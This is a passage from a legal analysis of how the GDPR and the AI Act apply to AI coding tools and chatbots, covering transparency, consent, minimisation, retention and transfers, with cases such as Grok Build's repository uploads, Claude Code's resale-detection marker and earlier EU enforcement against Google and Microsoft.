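- whether the person has to provide the data, and whether the company will use them for significant automated decisions.

The company must give this information when it obtains the data. Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), users of a free service should get the information before they sign up. For an app, it should be available in the store before download and then within two taps inside the app. It should also describe that particular app, so a link to the company's general privacy policy is not enough. Developers often install coding tools by typing a command, without visiting a store, so the nearest equivalent would be the installation page and a screen at first launch.

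A company can split a long notice into layers, with the essentials first and the details behind links. The Working Party recommends that the first layer include any processing that has a major effect on people or could surprise them. Copying a whole project when a developer asks about one file belongs in that first layer.

A notice that covers every item in Article 13 but does not mention that the provider uploads the user's repository in the background would probably still breach the GDPR. Article 13 does not expressly require a company to list the types of data it collects, probably because people usually know what they are handing over, and a provider could try to use this gap to defend the omission. But recital 39 says people should know that a company is collecting their data and to what extent, and the transparency principle in Article 5 also applies. The Working Party's examples of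 good wording all name the data, such as a customer's shopping history.

### Data taken by observation and data about other people

Article 13 applies even when a person does not knowingly hand over data. The CJEU decided this in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik*, a 2025 ruling about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. Sweden's data protection authority had fined the transport company for telling passengers too little. The company argued that it had collected the footage indirectly, which would have brought it under the more flexible rules of Article 14. According to the court's press release, *GDPR* (2025), data obtained by observing someone come directly from that person. The same reasoning covers a program that records how a developer works or reads the time zone of their computer.

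Article 13 has only one exception to the duty to inform people, for information they already have. Article 14 also exempts a company if informing people would defeat the purpose of the processing. Anthropic might have wanted to rely on that exemption for Claude Code's hidden marker, since announcing the check would have warned resellers. But if the marker was personal data taken from the user's computer, Article 13 applied and the exemption was unavailable. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)* notes that national law can restrict the duty for certain aims, but Anthropic would have to point to a law that did so. Anthropic could also have disclosed that it checked time zones and server addresses to detect resale without revealing where it hid the result.

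Article 14 applies to the 2,000 clients in the Lyon invoicing firm's test file. If the provider is the controller of the upload, it must give them much the same information as it gives users, and also tell them what types of data it holds and where it got the data. The deadline is usually one month, but it comes earlier if the provider contacts the clients or passes the data on before then.

The provider's best argument for not informing the clients would be that doing so takes disproportionate effort. It would have to search millions of uploaded files for names and then write to strangers, and the search might intrude on them more than the storage did. The Working Party wants such exceptions read narrowly. Even when this one applies, the company must protect the people concerned in other ways, including by making the information public, which a provider that has kept the uploads secret has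 not done.

The invoicing firm has its own duty to tell clients who receives their data. Even if it names its AI provider as a recipient, it cannot inform clients of an upload it does not know about.

### Why "to improve our services" is too vague

The Working Party gives "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of bad practice, because readers cannot tell which services the company means or how the data will help develop them. It makes the same criticism of "research purposes" and "personalised services". Companies should also avoid words such as "may" and "might" unless they can show why they need them.

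"We use data to improve our services" is also too vague. It could describe counting crashes, having an engineer read a failed conversation, or training a model on a company's entire source code. These uses affect people very differently, so someone might accept one and refuse another. The phrase also does not specify which data the AI company collects.

A clearer notice for a tool like Grok Build might read: "When you start a session, we copy your project folder and its change history to our servers. We keep the copy for 30 days and use it to find faults in the tool." A developer could use this notice to decide whether to install the tool. Even with the notice, the company would still need a legal basis for the copying to be lawful.

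A provider does not have to list every future improvement in advance. It can update the notice when it adds a purpose, as long as it informs people before the new use starts. The Working Party wants a reasonable interval between the announcement and the new use, and a longer one if the use is more intrusive or less expected.

### When consent is valid

Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

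Consent is informed only if the person knows at least who the controller is and what the data are for, and it is specific only if it relates to a defined purpose. Under Article 7, a request for consent in a longer document must stand out clearly from the rest. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree separately to different operations where separate choices would be appropriate. When judging whether people consented freely, authorities and courts must also take particular account of whether a company made its service conditional on data it did not need.

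Many AI companies would struggle to meet these conditions with a single "help improve" switch. Christakis found that providers use this label to cover several activities, including training new models, refining safety filters and analysing how people use the product. A user who wants to help engineers fix faults but does not want a model to learn from private conversations cannot choose one without the other.

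The wording of an opt-out setting can also put pressure on users. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls this "guiltshaming", because it presents refusal as a failure to help others. The label alone would probably not invalidate consent, but it describes the benefit of sharing conversations and leaves out the risks.

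Usually, though, companies turn these switches on by default, so the switches do not record consent. King and colleagues report that the developers that mentioned the GDPR in their policies all claimed legitimate interest as their basis for collecting data. When a company relies on legitimate interest, the switch is a way to object, and the conditions for valid consent do not apply to it. The company must still describe the switch accurately and respect the user's choice.

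In February 2026, Christakis found that clicking a feedback button at OpenAI or xAI overrode a user's training opt-out. The companies could argue that clicking is voluntary and that they disclose the consequence. But xAI explained it on a help page, not beside the opt-out, and few people who rate an answer would expect to allow training on everything they had written before it. The click is therefore weak evidence that they consented or withdrew their objection. A short message asking whether the company may train on the conversation would solve the problem.

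### Not sending, not storing, not reviewing and not training

A user who wants privacy may be looking for any of four protections, and a company can provide one without the others.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not sending | Data leaving the device | Nothing on the provider's servers, since it never receives the data |
| Not storing | The provider keeping a copy after it has answered | The data still pass through its servers |
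| No staff review | Employees and contractors reading the content | The provider can store the content, scan it automatically and train on it |
| Not training | The provider using the content to build later models | The provider can collect and store the content, and staff can read it |

Only the first control guarantees the other three. Few cloud services can offer it for everything, because they need the user's question to answer it, but a coding tool can apply it to files unrelated to the task. The line in Grok Build's configuration file worked this way for project uploads, whereas the company's /privacy command controlled storage.

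A training opt-out is the weakest of the four for a user worried about confidentiality. Christakis reports that ChatGPT keeps conversations in the user's history after the user turns training off, so the setting does not control storage. Anthropic could still use a conversation flagged by its safety filters to train safety models after the user opted out. Google stored Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when users had switched off the setting that saves their activity.

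Companies also combine controls that users might prefer to set separately. Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controlled both whether users could return to old conversations and whether Google could use them to improve its models. Someone who needed the history for work had to let Google use it for that purpose too. Christakis recommends separate controls for history, storage periods and training, so that people can refuse one use without losing an unrelated feature.

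### Did "Improve the model" mislead Grok Build's users?

The label's literal wording covered only training, and nobody has shown that xAI trained on a project after its owner switched the setting off. Developers also know that a cloud tool has to send some code to a server. The Working Party lets companies consider their audience, so a notice for professionals can assume more understanding than one for children.

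A developer's technical knowledge would lead them to expect the tool to send the files it needed, not the whole project and its history. The Hacker News points out that training and uploading had separate controls, and that xAI had shown users only the one for training. Someone who switched that setting off could reasonably conclude that xAI would now take only what it needed to answer. Christakis cites British research in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots, but this supports the point only indirectly because the research did not test how developers interpret a switch.

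Whether the label misled people therefore depends mainly on what else xAI told them. If xAI had explained on a screen at first launch that Grok Build copied the project regardless of the setting, the same label would have been fair. cereblab found no such explanation in the installation and quickstart materials. Unless xAI clearly disclosed the uploads somewhere else that users would see, the setting probably breached the fairness and transparency principles, even if its label was literally true.

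ZCode's "Repository snapshot index" switch is harder to defend. Its name referred to the data the tool was collecting, and few users could have guessed that the switch only controlled what Z.ai's server did with a snapshot after receiving it.

Consumer law supports the same conclusion. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, information can be misleading even if it is factually correct, when its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and influence a decision such as whether to buy or keep using a product. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade, so it would help a hobby programmer but not a freelancer working for a client.

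### The defence that general terms covered the upload

An AI company accused of hidden collection can sometimes defend itself on the ground that its users accepted a policy allowing it to collect content and improve its services. For example, if a user attaches a spreadsheet to a question and the policy explains that the company stores attachments to provide the chat history, the user can hardly claim to be surprised. The company also need not display all the details at that moment, because the CJEU accepted in the body-camera case that the most important points can appear on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place.

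The defence is much weaker when a tool copies a project in the background. ZCode's policy covered code that users submitted in conversation, and a developer who asks a question has not submitted every file in the folder. The Working Party also says that users should not have to search through terms and conditions for privacy information. Even a precise sentence about uploads might not be sufficient notice if the company put it deep in a contract, because surprising uses belong in the first layer of a privacy notice.

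A company may also cite a licence in its terms. Christakis reports that X, the social network through which many people use Grok, revised its terms in January 2026 to give itself a licence to use prompts and outputs "for any purpose", including training. Such a licence can permit X to copy text whose copyright the user owns, but it does not replace a legal basis under the GDPR, and users cannot waive the rights of the relatives or clients they mention. The broad wording is also hard to reconcile with a privacy setting for excluding the same conversations from training.

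A provider also may not use its terms to shift its duties onto the users who enter data, according to the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT, which Christakis quotes. Google must therefore handle confidential information lawfully even if a user ignores Gemini's warning not to enter it.

The defence would succeed only if users had seen, before the first upload, a notice written for that tool that described the copying of whole projects. The dispute would then shift from disclosure to whether the copying was necessary and had a legal basis.

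### What AI companies' policies disclose

King and colleagues examined how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI described their use of chatbot conversations. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to find the documents that users see in the product. They coded 28 documents by hand, mainly using categories from California's privacy law.

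The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, but the evidence for Amazon was weaker. Amazon's written policies did not address the question, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, where Amazon told users that it might keep their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". The notice mentions models, unlike the vaguest policies, but a reader still has to infer that conversations become training data.

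The main policy often left out important details. The researchers had to consult six documents for OpenAI alone, and in nearly every case they found practices in a secondary document that the main policy didn't mention. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training. The other companies may also do this without saying so in the documents the researchers read. Google's policies allowed training on uploaded files, while Microsoft's excluded it.

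These findings suggest a problem that European regulators would recognise. The Working Party allows layered notices, but it also wants all the information to be available in one place for anyone who looks for it. If trained researchers had trouble piecing that information together, ordinary users are unlikely to manage it. The findings do not prove a breach of the GDPR, because the study was mainly about American law and did not examine what happened on the companies' servers.

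Christakis' February 2026 comparison of five chatbots covers a slightly different group that includes Grok and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy mentioned a right to opt out of training but did not clearly describe where to find the setting or what it affected. Claude's training choice was easier to notice because Anthropic presented it at sign-up. Christakis found that providers said human review was limited to some conversations but rarely explained what would trigger it for a particular one. Storage rules were equally hard to predict. Anthropic kept flagged conversations for up to two years, while the providers of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek gave no separate period for conversations that staff had reviewed.

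Policies also change quickly. The Working Party expects companies to announce important changes in a separate message well before they take effect and to explain the likely impact. It considers it unfair to tell users to check the policy regularly. Anthropic's 2025 change to its training policy met part of this standard, because existing users had to respond to a prompt and had about a month to do so. But the training setting was on by default, and reopening an old conversation made it subject to the current setting. King and colleagues note that companies usually email customers about major changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, which contain many of the details on AI.

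Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms, found that companies adapt such changes to local law. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn began using EU members' profiles and public posts for AI training in 2025 and offered them an opt-out. LinkedIn was already using US members' data this way. In December 2025, Meta began allowing itself to use conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertising, except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A description of a company's practices in the United States may therefore be wrong for users in the EU.

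Regulators are now checking notices. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced that 25 data protection authorities would examine compliance with Articles 12 to 14 in various industries during the year. They planned to compare findings in the second half of 2026 and then prepare a joint report.

### The AI Act's public summary of training data

The AI Act adds a duty to inform the public. Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. The duty applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and open-source models are not exempt. A business that builds a coding tool on someone else's model does not have to publish a summary unless it modifies the model so extensively that it becomes a provider itself.

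The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers public datasets, licensed data, material collected from websites, synthetic data and user data at all stages of training, including later fine-tuning. In the part on user data, the provider must state whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, such as their prompts, or on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it must describe those products in general terms and state the type of data, such as text or images.

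The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If xAI or Z.ai trained a new model on repositories that their tools had uploaded, the company would have to acknowledge the use of user data in the summary. It would not have to mention that the tools had taken whole projects, name the people affected or explain whether they had been able to refuse. The summary would not include repositories that the company stored but never used for training. However, a developer who reads in a summary that a company trained on user data can use the GDPR's right of access to ask what personal data the company holds about them and for what purposes.

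## How much may a provider collect, and how long may it keep it?

A provider that has told its users about the collection and has a legal basis must still take no more personal data than its purpose requires, delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them, and be able to prove that it does so. The CJEU applied these limits in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), holding that Meta could not target advertising on Facebook using all the personal data it had gathered, without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. An AI company that keeps every upload indefinitely "to improve the model" would face the same objection.

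### A minimisation test for a coding tool

Data minimisation depends on the purpose, so a provider has to start by naming one. It can then list the data it needs for that purpose, compare the list with what the tool sends, and look for a design that would do the job with less. For tools that upload whole projects, as Grok Build and ZCode did, four purposes are plausible:

| Purpose | Data needed | What a whole-project upload adds | Less intrusive design |
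|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The prompt and the relevant code | Unrelated files and the project's history | Send only the files the tool opens for the task, with passwords masked |
| Searching a large project | The current source files | History, cached files, customer records | Build the index on the user's computer |
| Finding faults in the tool | The error, the software version and the steps before the failure | Every file, even from sessions without a fault | Offer a report that the user can read before sending |
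| Restoring earlier versions | Recent changes to the files | A copy on the provider's servers | Keep the earlier versions on the user's computer |

In cereblab's 12 GB test, Grok Build exchanged only 192 KB with the model but sent gigabytes to storage. xAI would therefore need a purpose other than answering the prompt for almost all the data it received.

The ratio is a poor guide to ordinary projects, however, because the test repository was unusually large and consisted of random data. In the "OK" test, cereblab captured an upload of only about 150 KB, less than the model traffic in the large test. That upload still contained the whole project, though the task required none of it. A regulator would therefore look at the kind of data as well as the volume, since a small file listing 2,000 clients' unpaid bills matters more than several gigabytes of random numbers.

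A provider cannot know in advance which files a task will require, but the assistant can identify them as it works and send each one when it opens it. xAI may already have had the means to limit its uploads in this way. In the program, cereblab found a reference to a component called "file_access_tracker", which suggests that Grok Build recorded which files it opened. The only limit cereblab saw in the server's settings was a maximum of 1 GiB per file, which would exclude hardly any source code.

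The less intrusive designs have drawbacks too. A password filter misses unusual formats, and it can get in the way when the developer's question is about the configuration file itself. Replacing only the password, rather than the whole line, mostly solves the second problem. Local indexing can slow down an old laptop. A provider that receives embeddings instead of code may still be able to recover some of the content. In *Text Embeddings Reveal Almost As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues showed that they could often reconstruct short passages exactly. The GDPR does not require a provider to choose the design that collects the least regardless of its drawbacks, but the provider must be able to explain why a less intrusive design would not have served its purpose.

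### Setting a storage period for each purpose

The GDPR sets no general maximum storage period, so the controller has to set one for each purpose and be able to justify it. For a coding assistant, this might mean deleting code once the model has generated its response, keeping a session for as long as the developer wants to return to it, and keeping a crash report until engineers have fixed the fault. The provider may need billing records for years, but those do not have to include the prompts.

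In the Hungarian case *Digi*, the CJEU allowed a company to copy customer data for testing, but held that it could keep the copy only for as long as it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi had left the test database in place for almost a year and a half, until an ethical hacker got into it. If xAI collected projects for debugging, as Musk suggested, the same limit would apply.

Some providers tie the storage period to another choice the user makes. At one provider, agreeing to training extends storage from 30 days to five years. The company can argue that it needs the conversations for several generations of models, but it would have to show why it needs all of them for that long, including those it filtered out or has already used.

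### Why retention by default is hard to justify

Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into its product (protection by design) and to choose protective default settings (protection by default). The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) explain that the article does not require any particular technology, but the measures a company chooses must work. The company should document them and may use measurable indicators to show that they work. For a coding tool, a useful indicator would be the share of planted passwords that a filter catches before upload. A company may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it cannot use cost as a reason to have none. The duty also covers systems already in operation, so a provider has to review old upload features as well as new ones.

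Under Article 25(2), a controller may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers the amount of data, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who can access the data. The Hunton Privacy Blog's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) reports that, under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company should by default delete or anonymise data it does not need after the initial processing, and should be able to justify objectively anything it keeps.

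Until July 2026, xAI retained coding data from Grok Build by default. When a developer asks Grok Build to correct code, xAI needs to process that code until the answer is complete. Keeping it afterwards to debug the tool serves a second purpose that the developer has not requested. The safest way to comply with Article 25(2) is to leave such retention off until the user turns it on.

xAI could reply that the controller decides what its purposes are. If debugging is a lawful purpose and requires stored sessions, then storing them by default is "necessary" for it. The wording of Article 25(2) leaves room for this argument, and the article does not turn every setting into an opt-in. But xAI would have to show why it needed sessions from all users, when volunteers' sessions or those with a fault might have been enough.

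Keeping a chatbot's conversation history is easier to defend, because many users expect to be able to return to past conversations. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" that users could select before discussing sensitive subjects such as their health. It would set strict storage limits, allow no training or advertising, and keep human review to a minimum. It would also use encryption, so that users did not have to rely only on the provider's promises.

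Article 25 binds controllers, so when the Lyon invoicing firm buys a coding assistant and is the controller for its use, it must choose a suitable product and check its settings. The EDPB also holds the firm responsible for the processing its provider carries out on its behalf.

### Security and impact assessments

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to protect personal data in proportion to the risk. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was adequate.

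Storing other people's repositories raises the risk considerably, because the passwords in them can open other systems. A thief who broke in might use them to reach the customer databases of thousands of companies. The provider should restrict which employees can open the files and log each access. Encryption protects the files less if those employees can also use the key. Z.ai held the key to ZCode's archives, so it would need access records of the kind Chengming demanded to show that nobody had misused the key.

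Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it begins any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must contain:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned;
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

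The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines on data protection impact assessments list nine signs of high risk, including large-scale processing, highly personal data and innovative technology. A company will usually need an assessment if two of them are present. A tool that copies entire projects from many users would probably need one, since it uses new technology to process data on a large scale. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the company must consult its supervisory authority before it starts processing.

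An assessment has to cover people who never used the product. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that people who write to someone with an AI agent connected to their email are likely to be unaware of the agent. An assessment of a coding tool should likewise consider whether clients whose data appears in a test file know about the tool.

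The GDPR does not require companies to publish their data protection impact assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI or Z.ai carried one out. A data protection authority can demand to see the assessment. A company that was required to carry one out and cannot produce it has broken Article 35, even if no data leaked.

### Sending data outside the EU

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A transfer is lawful if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. Otherwise, the sender normally needs safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Since the CJEU's *Schrems II* ruling in 2020, the sender must also check whether the destination's law would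 prevent the recipient from keeping that promise.

The Commission's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission has adopted no such decision for China. A company that sends data there must show that the clauses and any extra measures, such as encryption with a key kept in Europe, give protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. ZCode's encryption would not have counted as such a measure, because Z.ai held the key.

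These rules still apply to data stored in Europe if staff elsewhere can open it. In its 2025 decision on TikTok, the DPC treated remote access from China as a transfer. It also found that TikTok's 2021 privacy policy had not named the countries involved, as Mondaq's *Data Protection Enforcement in Ireland* reports.

Chapter V does not cover all data sent abroad. According to the EDPB's guidelines on transfers, a transfer requires one controller or processor to pass data to another. A hobby programmer in Lyon who sends a prompt directly to a company in California is neither, so this is not a transfer. If the prompt goes to the company's Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary makes a transfer when it passes the prompt on to California. An employer that sends client data to an American provider also makes one.

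The rules on transfers are hard to apply to a hidden upload from an employer's laptop, because the employer never decided to send anything. The provider might argue that it collected the data itself, so no transfer took place. That argument would help it little, because the GDPR could still apply to the provider under Article 3(2), and the provider would then have to address the risks of foreign access under Article 32.

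### Detecting abuse without warning the abusers

The best argument for collecting data without telling users is that disclosure can defeat the purpose, since a reseller who knows which signal gives an account away will remove it. AI companies do face this kind of abuse. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations" that buy access to Claude abroad and resell it in China, as well as accounts for sale on Taobao and Telegram. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a massive distillation campaign.

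The GDPR recognises an interest in preventing abuse. According to Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*, recital 47 gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, and recital 49 gives network and information security, including preventing unauthorised access and damage to systems. Both recitals cover only processing that is strictly necessary, and recital 49 also requires it to be proportionate. The recitals help a company with the first step of the legitimate-interest test, but the company must still pass the other two.

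Resale and distillation fit these recitals only in part. A reseller who opens accounts with stolen cards commits fraud, while one who shares a paid account may only be breaking a contract. Distillation need not damage a system or expose stored data, so recital 49 fits it poorly. Anthropic does not depend on either recital, because *KNLTB* allows a purely commercial interest, but where the recitals do not fit, it cannot point to an example in the GDPR itself.

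The provider must still tell people about the processing. It could write: "We check connection settings, including the server address and time zone, to detect resale and copying of our models. We keep the result for 90 days." It could leave out the list of suspicious addresses, the threshold for blocking an account and where the program records the result. Anthropic already makes general statements of this kind. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman has said publicly that the company uses a range of evolving detection systems, including identity verification. His statement shows that a company can disclose that it looks for abuse without explaining how to avoid detection, though he did not mention the time-zone check.

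### Were Claude Code's markers proportionate?

Anthropic has a good argument that it collected little data. The check reduced a server address and a time zone to one of eight combinations, collected no files and ran only for users who had set a custom address. Identity verification is much more intrusive, because the company may have to examine an official document. If the marker helped Anthropic choose a few accounts to examine more closely, it could have spared many other users from verification.

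The critics' best argument is that the check worked poorly. Thereallo argues that a serious adversary could easily evade it, so it mostly singled out ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. It is hard to call a measure strictly necessary if it rarely catches the people it targets.

Putting the marker in the prompt created a separate privacy problem because, as the software developer Schmalbach notes, a third-party router that receives the prompt can see the marker. The router's operator already knows its own address, but it could also learn from the date format that the user's computer was set to a Chinese time zone. Anthropic could have avoided this by encrypting the result in a separate field, although a reseller could then have removed the field.

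The small amount of data Anthropic collected probably satisfies the minimisation principle for an initial experiment. The secrecy is much harder to defend, and so is leaving the check in place once the stronger protections that Anthropic engineer Shihipar mentioned were sufficient. From then on, the check was no longer necessary, even if it had been at the start.

### How long to keep flagged conversations

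A provider that flags a conversation for suspected abuse has reasons to keep it longer than an ordinary one. It may need the conversation to recognise a repeat offender, answer an appeal against a ban or support a report to the police. If a reviewer decides that the filter made a mistake, most of these reasons no longer apply, and the provider should return the conversation to its normal storage period.

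Christakis found retention periods of up to two years for flagged conversations at Anthropic and up to seven years for safety scores. The period for each category therefore needs its own justification. A score takes up less space and reveals less than the conversation, which favours keeping it longer. But once the provider has deleted the conversation, neither the user nor the provider can check whether the score was right. This is a problem under the accuracy principle, particularly if the score can still lead to a ban.

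Christakis recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when they send a conversation for human review, or give users a log of the kinds of access that have taken place. A provider could delay the notice if it would alert someone under active investigation, but it has less reason to withhold the notice from a user it has already cleared.

### When a court orders a company to keep more

Sometimes the law requires a company to keep data for longer than its own policy allows. A French company, for example, must keep its accounting records for ten years. A duty under EU or national law can provide the legal basis for keeping the data, but only for the records it covers. A duty to keep subscription invoices does not require an AI provider to keep subscribers' conversations.

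A foreign court order is harder to deal with, as OpenAI found in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order applied even to supposedly temporary chats. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it would normally have removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

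OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, Judge Stein rejected this argument and pointed out that OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons. That may settle the matter under American law, but a clause in the terms does not create a legal basis under the GDPR. The order itself does not create one either, because Article 6(3) recognises only obligations under EU or member-state law.

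OpenAI could instead rely on its legitimate interest in obeying the court and defending itself. Article 17 also allows a company to refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims. Both arguments apply only if keeping the data was necessary, and it is doubtful that a copyright dispute required the deleted chats of users across Europe. However, OpenAI reduced the intrusion by storing the data separately and limiting access to a small, audited legal and security team.

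The preservation order required the company to store the chats rather than disclose them, so Article 48 did not directly apply. Under that article, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without one, the company may still be able to transfer the data on another ground in Chapter V, which includes a narrow exception for transfers necessary for legal claims.

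The parties agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs, and Judge Ona Wang approved the change on 9 October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs as of 26 September. The company had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI confirmed in a 22 October update that it still held some user data from April to September 2025 but was no longer required to keep conversations from those European countries.

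European users therefore went several months without the promised 30-day deletion, although none of them was a party to the case. Business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers.

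## How have EU regulators treated undisclosed collection by large technology companies?

EU regulators have repeatedly found undisclosed collection unlawful, both before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They fined some companies amounts ranging from €100,000 to €403 million, while others changed their products and were not fined.

### Street View cars that recorded Wi-Fi traffic

Between 2008 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's Street View also recorded the Wi-Fi networks they passed. Google wanted the networks' names and positions because a phone can use nearby routers to determine its location. But the software in the cars also stored whatever people were sending over unencrypted networks. Inside Privacy reports that this included emails, passwords, photographs and chat logs.

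After Hamburg's data protection commissioner made an inquiry, Google admitted recording this content, according to Telecompaper's *Google fined EUR 145,000 for illegal Wi-Fi network recording*. Google said it had collected the data by mistake. The US Federal Communications Commission later found that the engineer who wrote the program had intended to record the content and had told two colleagues, one of them a senior manager. Google's management may still not have understood what the cars were doing.

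In May 2010, France's CNIL ordered Google to stop collecting data covertly. On 17 March 2011, it fined the company €100,000 under the French Data Protection Act, the CNIL's largest fine since it gained the power to impose them in 2004. By then Google had stopped recording from its Street View cars and deleted the data, as EDRi notes, but the CNIL fined it partly because it was still gathering Wi-Fi data through phones that used its Latitude location service. Google had also withheld information the CNIL had requested, including source code.

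The Hamburg commissioner, Johannes Caspar, fined Google €145,000 in April 2013, after prosecutors had dropped a criminal case. Google earned that much in about two minutes at the time, but German law capped such fines at €150,000 for negligence. Silicon UK reports that Caspar called the affair one of the largest known data breaches and complained that regulators could punish violations only at "discount prices".

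### Telemetry in Windows 10 and Office

Windows 10, released in July 2015, sent telemetry to Microsoft by default. Users of the Home and Pro editions could reduce it but not switch it off. Press reports and letters from political parties alerted the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, to the problem, according to the CNIL's account reproduced in *Windows 10* (Jacob, 2017). The CNIL carried out seven online checks between April and June 2016, and on 30 June it gave Microsoft three months to comply with French law.

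The CNIL objected that Microsoft was collecting excessive telemetry, as Hunton reports, and tracking people's web browsing without their consent. Microsoft then cut the data it collected at the "basic" level by almost half, according to Neowin. The CNIL accepted that the remaining data were necessary to keep the system working and secure, and closed the case in June 2017 without a fine.

The Dutch data protection authority was still dissatisfied in October 2017. It found that Microsoft did not explain clearly what it did with the data, so users could not give valid consent through the Windows settings (Mackie, 2017, *Windows 10 Runs Afoul of Dutch Privacy Regulations*). The investigators had needed an internal Microsoft tool to read the telemetry. Even the basic telemetry level included data "of a sensitive nature", according to gHacks' *Microsoft butts heads with Dutch DPA over Windows 10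 Privacy*.

The Dutch authority threatened a sanction but did not impose one, because Microsoft agreed to change Windows and released the changes in 2018. When the authority checked them in 2019, it found that Microsoft had kept the agreement. It also found new signs of unlawful collection and passed these to Ireland's DPC, by then Microsoft's lead authority.

The pressure on Microsoft over Office came from a customer, the Dutch government. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* explains that the government commissioned a consultancy to carry out a data protection impact assessment while negotiating with Microsoft about software for some 300,000 workstations. The government published the results on 7 November 2018. The consultancy found that Microsoft collected between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event from Office, compared with about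 1,000 from Windows. Administrators could not switch the collection off, and they could not see what Office was sending because it encoded the data.

Microsoft's policy was to keep content out of diagnostic data, but the assessment found email subject lines and document titles in some logs, according to Bernier's *Report Uncovers Microsoft Office Data Collection Mechanism* (2018). Microsoft also kept diagnostic data indefinitely and offered no tool for deleting the older records. It told TNW (2018) that it was committed to its customers' privacy and looked forward to resolving the ministry's concerns.

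Microsoft and the Dutch government settled the matter by contract in May 2019. Microsoft agreed to act only as a processor for its online services, to use personal data for three defined purposes and to let the government audit it. Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* reports that Microsoft had dealt with all eight risks in the desktop version by June 2019, but had not yet applied those measures to the web version or the mobile apps. Later that year, Microsoft offered similar terms to its commercial customers worldwide.

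Few customers have the bargaining power that comes with 300,000 workstations. The Lyon invoicing firm could not have negotiated this contract, but it could benefit from the terms once Microsoft had offered them to everyone.

### Contractors listening to voice recordings

In July 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, which contractors had been transcribing to improve speech recognition. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reports that some captured people discussing their love lives. VRT found that 153 of the conversations had been recorded by accident, after the device mistook another sound for its activation phrase. Google gave the same explanation for the accidental recordings and defended the review as a way to improve its product.

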